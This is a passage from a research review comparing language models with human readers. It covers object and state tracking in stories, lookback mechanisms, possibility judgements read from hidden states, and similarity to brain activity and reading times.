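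The changed objects don't rule out shortcuts that depend on the rest of the text. In some of the published examples, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place that the story never mentioned. A model could reject it simply because it prefers words it has already read. Suppose the wrong place is a random choice from the other three of the four places that the stories use. A solver that rejects unmentioned places and otherwise guesses would then get these scores:

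| Level | Objects | Places in the story | Score of this solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The shortcut would average about 65% over the mix of stories the models received, so it can't account for 89.6%. But it would make accuracy fall as the stories get more complex, even in a model that tracks nothing. A similar fall in models and people is therefore weak evidence that small models handle the stories as people do.

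The questions also differ from the one about the chest, because the story always states the answer. To locate the watch in Anna's story, a solver only has to find the last sentence that mentions it and read off the place. The boxes task requires more, because the model has to collect everything in a box and leave out what someone has removed. This difference may explain much of the gap between 410 million parameters and 13 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron likewise suggest that the earlier figures reflect the demands of the boxes task. Their results don't show whether training on code is necessary, because the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 includes some code.

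### Why instruction tuning helped only one kind of answer

Drożdż and Heilbron also asked models to name the place in a single word, as people did in recall. Base models did no better than chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points. The tuned model with 1 billion parameters scored 55.3%, and the one with 32 billion scored 93.5%.

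Instruction tuning didn't improve accuracy on the comparison of probabilities, and it lowered the smallest OLMo 2 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.0%. Comparing two continuations requires only the ability to continue text, which a base model has already learned. To give a one-word answer, the model must also treat the question as something to answer and keep to the required form. Instruction tuning teaches this, so it can let the model answer with information that previously affected only its predictions. The smallest model may have done worse on the comparison because tuning also changes how a model continues ordinary stories, which would make the probabilities a poorer measure of what it has encoded.

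### Looking back for the answer

Accuracy doesn't show how a model finds the object. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models find objects in boxes whose contents never change, and reported that training on arithmetic greatly improved this ability. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) extended the work to stories in which characters may believe different things.

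Take a story in which Ann fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a mug with tea, and neither sees what the other does. On the paper's account, the model gives each character, object and content a label for its order of appearance. Ben is the second character, the mug the second object and tea the second content. The model stores copies of the labels for Ben and the mug together with the label for tea. Asked what Ben believes is in the mug, it works in two steps:

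1. In the binding lookback, it searches for the stored group with the second character and the second object, and retrieves the label "second content".
2. In the answer lookback, it uses that label to find the word "tea" in the story and gives it as the answer.

A patch can test this account. If the experimenter replaces the retrieved label with "first content", the model should answer "milk". If the patch comes from another story, in which the first content is juice, the answer should still be "milk", because the patch transfers a position rather than a word.

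In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of patch with the boxes. They took the last token's hidden state from a text with different objects in a different order and patched it into the middle layers of CodeLlama 13B. The model then tended to name objects from the original text in the positions indicated by the other text. They say this agrees with the main finding of the earlier lookback studies, that the model passes on an order label rather than the word itself.

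In stories like Ann and Ben's, a question about what someone believes has the same answer as a question about what that person did. To answer correctly, a model has to keep the two characters' actions apart, which it can do with the labels, but it doesn't need the idea that beliefs can be false.

### Objects that disappear from every box

A reader who updates a picture of the situation after each sentence would know where every object is before any question is asked. Tang and colleagues looked for such a picture in CodeLlama at the last token before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box each object in the text was in were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

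The hidden states of the sentences describing changes didn't contain the updated contents of the boxes either. At the last token, the box's earlier contents were not easier to decode in earlier layers, so the layers didn't go through the changes in order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once, when the text finally names the box. Linear probes could miss a representation stored in a more complicated form, but the way the model handles removals supports their conclusion.

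When a text includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar as removed. A probe could read this mark at both the word "jar" and the box number. Erasing it at "jar" in early layers made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore uses the mark on the object, which applies to every box, and apparently does not use the information that links the removal to a particular box.

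In the original test, this shortcut causes no errors because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
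| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat is not an entirely fair test, because nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The pills don't have this ambiguity. When the researchers erased the mark in texts where the models had failed, the missing object returned in 59% to 74% of cases in the first two situations. For the peach, it returned in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to account for the order of events. Llama's 1% shows that a larger model can do this.

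A model with such a mark could correctly answer that the chest is empty without representing it as empty, because with "key" suppressed it has no object left to name. A correct answer to the classic question is therefore less conclusive than it seems.

### Combining changes in groups

Models can learn a more reliable method when researchers train them for it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

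Suppose the objects are in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two places, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Working step by step gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The associative algorithm instead combines neighbouring instructions. The first pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, and so does the second pair, so together they turn ABC into CAB. The model can combine both pairs in the same layer and merge the results in the next. Four instructions need two rounds instead of four, and 100 need only seven, because each round doubles the number of instructions that one result covers.

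The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Here it is even, which leaves only the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then chooses among these by combining instructions in groups.

Li and colleagues predicted what probing and patching would show for each method. If a model worked step by step, the number of changes it had processed would grow by the same amount in each layer. In the trained models this number grew roughly exponentially, as it would if they grouped the changes. Some models also encoded in early layers whether the number of swaps was even or odd, and these models generally did worse on long sequences. These patterns match the two algorithms, but other methods could produce them too.

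Belinda Li, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) that instead of following changes step by step, the models "organize them into hierarchies". This method still finds the correct order after every change, but it doesn't derive each order from the one before. Whether models use it for ordinary text is an open question. In models without special training, Tang and colleagues found no sign of the intermediate results this method would produce. They suggest that the box task doesn't encourage models to compute them because each instruction names the object it affects.

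### Better scores and similar comprehension

The human participants in the story experiment read each story once, under time pressure, and answered from memory, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a proper comparison would let people reread the text after hearing the question, and said they themselves had no trouble with the boxes under those conditions. The scores of the largest models therefore show that they find an object's last stated place more reliably than hurried readers remember it, but not that people understand such stories less well. Drożdż and Heilbron compared only the error rates of people and models, and they say it remains to be seen whether both make the same kinds of mistakes.

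*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tests for a closer resemblance between models and human readers. It uses texts from classic reading experiments, in which a phrase such as "the metal furniture" refers back to a chair that a mechanic kicked many sentences earlier. People read the phrase more slowly if two hours have passed in the story than if ten minutes have, even when the number of sentences in between is the same. The delay seems to depend on the situation in the story rather than the length of the text.

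Models have no reading times, so the researchers used surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. They tested five models with up to 24 billion parameters on four versions of each text, which combined a short or long time with a small or large distance in space. Surprisal should be lowest when both are small and highest when both are large. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B showed this pattern. A model whose four averages were in random order would show it one time in 12. Taken alone, distance had the expected effect in four of the five models.

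The models resembled people more when the differences were in the text itself. Surprisal followed the expected pattern in four of the five models when the researchers varied whether the title drew attention to the object and how many sentences came in between. But people also slow down when a story contains a second typical piece of furniture, such as a desk, that competes with the chair in memory. None of the five models showed the human pattern when Zhang and colleagues varied this competition and how typical the kicked object was of its category.

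## Model states and human judgements of likely and impossible events

Four test sentences describe someone cooling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire or with yesterday. Ice is ordinary, and snow is unusual but possible. Fire would break the laws of nature, though one can imagine a world where it works. "Yesterday" makes no sense in any world, because it isn't something anyone could use on a drink. These sentences test whether a model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones, whereas the stories with moving objects tested whether it kept track of events in a story.

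Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, call the four categories probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Earlier studies had compared the probabilities that models give to whole sentences and found them a poor guide to these categories. A sentence's probability also depends on many other things, including how common its words are. The team instead looked for the categories in the models' hidden states.

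### One direction for each distinction

The researchers used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). They ran the model on both, took each sentence's hidden state at the full stop in one layer, and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences over many pairs is a modal difference vector. Four categories can be paired in six ways, so each model has six such vectors.

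Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. A probable sentence has the state (3, 1) and its impossible partner has (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). A second pair, (5, 4) and (3, 3), gives (2, 1). The average difference is (2, 0), which the experimenter uses as a probe's weights to classify new pairs. If the new states are (4, 7) and (1, 9), their scores are 8 and 2, so the first sentence is classified as the probable one. Random guessing would be right half the time. The method only has to rank two sentences, which is easier than labelling one sentence by itself.

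The sentences used to build the vectors describe events that break physical laws or use an abstract noun where the verb needs a concrete one. The researchers then tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences. Only one contains impossible events, including biological ones such as someone about to be born with two wings. The other two include sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher". There is therefore only one test of whether the vectors still separate improbable from impossible events in new material.

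In the five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every distinction in the new collections, and sometimes much better. They also did better than random directions and the directions in which hidden states vary most. Some pairs were deliberately misleading. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is only odd, while "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense even though "microscope" suits the topic. In such pairs, the wrong sentence tended to have the higher probability, but the vectors reliably ranked the two sentences correctly.

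Results were mixed in the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so older training methods and data may explain part of the apparent threshold.

The distinctions appeared in roughly the same order with increasing model size, from earlier to later layers, and during the training of OLMo 2 7B. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble with that last distinction.

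### Sentences on which people disagree

So far, the right answers came from the researchers who wrote the sentences. Ordinary people don't always agree on them, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict how opinions divide. They used the vectors to give each sentence three scores, one for each step along the scale from probable to inconceivable. They then trained a logistic regression on these scores to predict what share of participants chose each category, always leaving the sentence being predicted out of the training data.

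The table shows examples for Gemma 2 9B, from a task where people judged events as possible or impossible.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
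| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Clear cases alone could produce a good overall match, so the researchers also compared entropy, which measures how divided people are. If p is the share of people choosing each answer, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.29 for a split of 95 to 5, and 1 for an even split between two answers. Predictions from the vectors matched the real entropies better than those from any baseline. Sentences that divided people tended to lie between the clusters for two categories.

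Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it gave the regression one number per sentence instead of three. But random directions also gave it three numbers and did worse than the vectors. Since the regression learned from people's answers, the result shows that information about human disagreement can be decoded from the model's states, not that a model asked about staying awake for five days would hesitate as people do.

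### A preliminary steering test

Lepori and colleagues give only preliminary evidence that models use the vectors. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". Steering towards "impossible" produced "new song" and "snake", and steering towards "inconceivable" produced "smile". Other attempts failed, such as when the researchers steered Llama towards "inconceivable" and Llama still wrote about people hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

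The unsteered models assigned progressively lower probability to continuations steered towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. But any strong disturbance makes text less probable, and the researchers didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length. The test also measures what the models write rather than how they judge events. To show that a model uses a vector to judge events, an experimenter would have to shift the hidden state of "clean a cloud" towards "probable" and check whether the model then answers that someone could do it.

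### Comparing patterns of difference

The regression needed a direction for each category. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares people and models without these directions. The researcher lists how different each pair of items is for people, makes the same list for the model, and correlates the two lists.

Three items form three pairs. Suppose the differences between the items in each pair are 1, 4 and 5 for people and 2, 3 and 6 for the model. The values differ, but both lists put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the size of the gaps, is 0.85. The comparison uses only the differences within each system, so it can relate different kinds of data, such as people's ratings, a model's hidden states and brain scans.

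Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, applied RSA to 240 sentences. Half were plain, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang, such as "This food is gas". The other half were versions altered to lose that quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Over 200 students and several models rated sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how concerning they were. The difference between two sentences is the distance between their lists of 40 ratings.

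The table shows correlations between model and human ratings, and between the differences in those ratings from sentence to sentence. The second prompt told models to stay within the scale and give a one-sentence reason.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Differences, first prompt | Differences, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
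| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models can give human-like ratings while organising meaning differently from people, especially for idioms and slang. Their data can't establish this, because both measures use the models' ratings and neither uses hidden states. Noise may also explain part of the drop from the first measure to the second. The researchers averaged the ratings over the sentences in each category before correlating them, which cancels out many quirks of single sentences, but they computed the differences from single sentences.

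Comparing two halves of the human participants should show how much noise matters, but the paper reports the correlation for differences as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower figures are right, GPT-4 is much closer to the human level than the higher ones suggest.

Two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, did not consistently match human judgements more closely. Gemma 4 had a higher correlation than Gemma 3 for sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59) and slang (0.69 against 0.43), but the correlation for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three Gemma models. Because the three models come from different generations, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

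### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

Many comparisons with the brain use a method closer to probing. People read or hear a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and a model processes the same text. Researchers then fit a linear regression to predict the recording from the model's hidden states. These studies test only whether the model's activity and the brain's vary together, unlike Dehaene and Naccache's comparison with the global workspace.

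*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 can model the timing of activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language. The paper presents this as evidence that models and brains share principles of computation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) disputes such conclusions, using scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Some layers predicted brain activity better than others, but neither the models' surprisal nor how much they compressed information followed the same pattern across layers. The study suggests that the match between models and brains mainly reflects a structure of meanings that stays stable across layers, and that it doesn't show that the two compute alike.

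The meanings of individual words may account for most of that match. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* altered the sentences given to a model and found that word meaning contributed much more than word order to predicting brain scans. The predictions also didn't carry over easily to sentences about new subjects.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed sentences to separate the two. Thirty people in a scanner read 108 sentences, including "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers used RSA to compare brain activity with several ways of representing the sentences. Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every method correlated positively with brain activity, which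 is easy because most pairs have few words in common. The table shows the results in the brain's language regions for the 918 pairs from groups with similar words.

| Source of the differences between sentences | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| People's ratings of similarity | Close to 0 |
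| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs more similar under a method tend to be less similar in the brain. The transformers did better than the word average but worse than the two methods that explicitly encode roles. Fodor and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that transformers represent sentence meaning the way the brain does.

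All the correlations are small, though, including the one between human ratings and the scans, which makes the others harder to interpret. If people's judgements of meaning hardly match the scans on these pairs, a model could match those judgements perfectly and still show almost no correlation with the scans.

### Reading times and the layers inside a model

Researchers also compare reading times with a model's surprisal, as in the experiments with "the metal furniture", because people tend to spend longer on surprising words. But several studies found that large models predict reading times worse than small ones, so the better language models seemed less like people.

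Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that those studies looked only at the last layer. They used the logit lens to get word probabilities from every layer of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. For each layer, they predicted people's responses from the length and frequency of the current word and the previous two, plus the surprisal of the previous two. They then measured how much adding the current word's surprisal improved the fit.

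The best layer depended on the human measure. The table shows the improvement in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models. In the Maze task, people choose between two possible next words, which takes longer than ordinary reading.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at a word (Dundee corpus) | 16.49 | 17.41 | 10.44 |
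| Time before pressing a key for the next word (Natural Stories) | 23.59 | 21.16 | 7.11 |
| Time to choose the next word in the Maze task (Natural Stories) | 1.63 | 8.22 | 31.81 |

Later layers also tended to better predict the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

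Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing the best one gives them more chances of a good fit. The researchers checked this and found that typically about 80% of the inner layers of large models beat the best last-layer score in the same model family, so many layers fit well, at least with the logit lens. But larger models did worse, whichever layer the researchers used, on the Maze times for Natural Stories and on looking times in several other languages.

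Early layers may fit reading times because they use little context. Their surprisal resembled that of a simple model that predicts each word from only the one before it, and people, with their limited memory, may also rely on only part of the context as they read. But a good fit could also mean that a crude predictor is enough for these reading times. If adding the simple model's surprisal to the regression removed most of the early layers' advantage, we would learn little from the result about what is special to large models.

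### How similar patterns can come from different computations

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that similarity measures can go wrong even when researchers know exactly what a system computes. The paper describes a small network that learned to detect two properties of its input, an easy one that required only a weighted sum and a hard one. The network detected both perfectly on new examples, but just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the network's activity and the hard one for about 5%.

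RSA depends on distances, so the easy property dominates the result. Suppose a network stores the easy property as 0 or 10 and the hard one as 0 or 1. Two inputs that differ only in the easy property are 10 apart, two that differ only in the hard property are 1 apart, and two that differ in both are about 10.05 apart. In a second network that stores only the easy property, these distances are 10, 0 and 10. The two sets of distances are almost perfectly correlated, although the second network can't do the hard task.

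The same problem occurred in the trained networks. The network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. Different ways of computing the same hard property can produce different patterns of activity. The level of correlation between two systems therefore doesn't show whether they compute the same thing.

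This matters for the sentences about the cameraman and the director. McCoy and colleagues' edits showed that GPT-OSS uses information about structure, but that information could occupy a small part of a hidden state and hardly affect the distances between sentences. Lampinen and colleagues point out that brain recordings may have the same bias. The modal difference vectors are less susceptible to it, because the researchers built them from a chosen contrast instead of searching for the largest differences.

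### Shared categories and different processing

The plausibility study gives the best support here for the view that models converge on human-like categories. Its models were not trained on people's category judgements, yet their hidden states can predict where those judgements divide. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports on models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. It makes a stronger claim, based on the models' results on language tests, that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But if predicting brain activity and passing language tests both depend on information about word meaning, training models to do worse at the first could also make them worse at the second, whether or not they process language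 as people do.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models often match or surpass people while processing language quite differently. One of his examples is ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. People's ratings move towards the middle of the scale when they read other text first, but this effect largely disappears when they see a picture first. Models' ratings move towards the middle in both cases. Without a picture, the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's, and the difference appeared only when the conditions changed. Lappin suggests that people can set the picture aside while models keep it as part of the context.

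He gives a similar explanation for sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". People find such sentences harder as the nested phrases get longer. With a few examples in the prompt, a model with 70 billion parameters did better than people on almost all of these sentences, presumably because it doesn't have to hold the earlier words in a limited memory.

This evidence is mostly behavioural, so it can show that the processing differs somewhere but not which representations differ. Lappin also claims that models rely on pattern recognition instead of general reasoning, but his evidence for this comes largely from older models. For example, the planning tests he discusses used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

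Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* why both views can be partly right. A model and a person can solve the same problem with different representations and procedures. Whether the two appear to match also depends on what the researcher compares, such as surprisal, distances or written answers, because they can match on one measure and not on another. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend tests for which rival explanations predict different results, and comparisons between models that differ in a known way.

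The distinction between impossible and inconceivable events shows how models and people could share categories but process them differently. Lepori and colleagues found that sentences' scores on the vector for this distinction correlated with how easily people could picture what the sentences describe. They suggest that people may separate the two categories by trying to imagine the event, which experiments could test. The models in the study learned only from text, so they must have learned the distinction from how people write, even if people make it by picturing the event.
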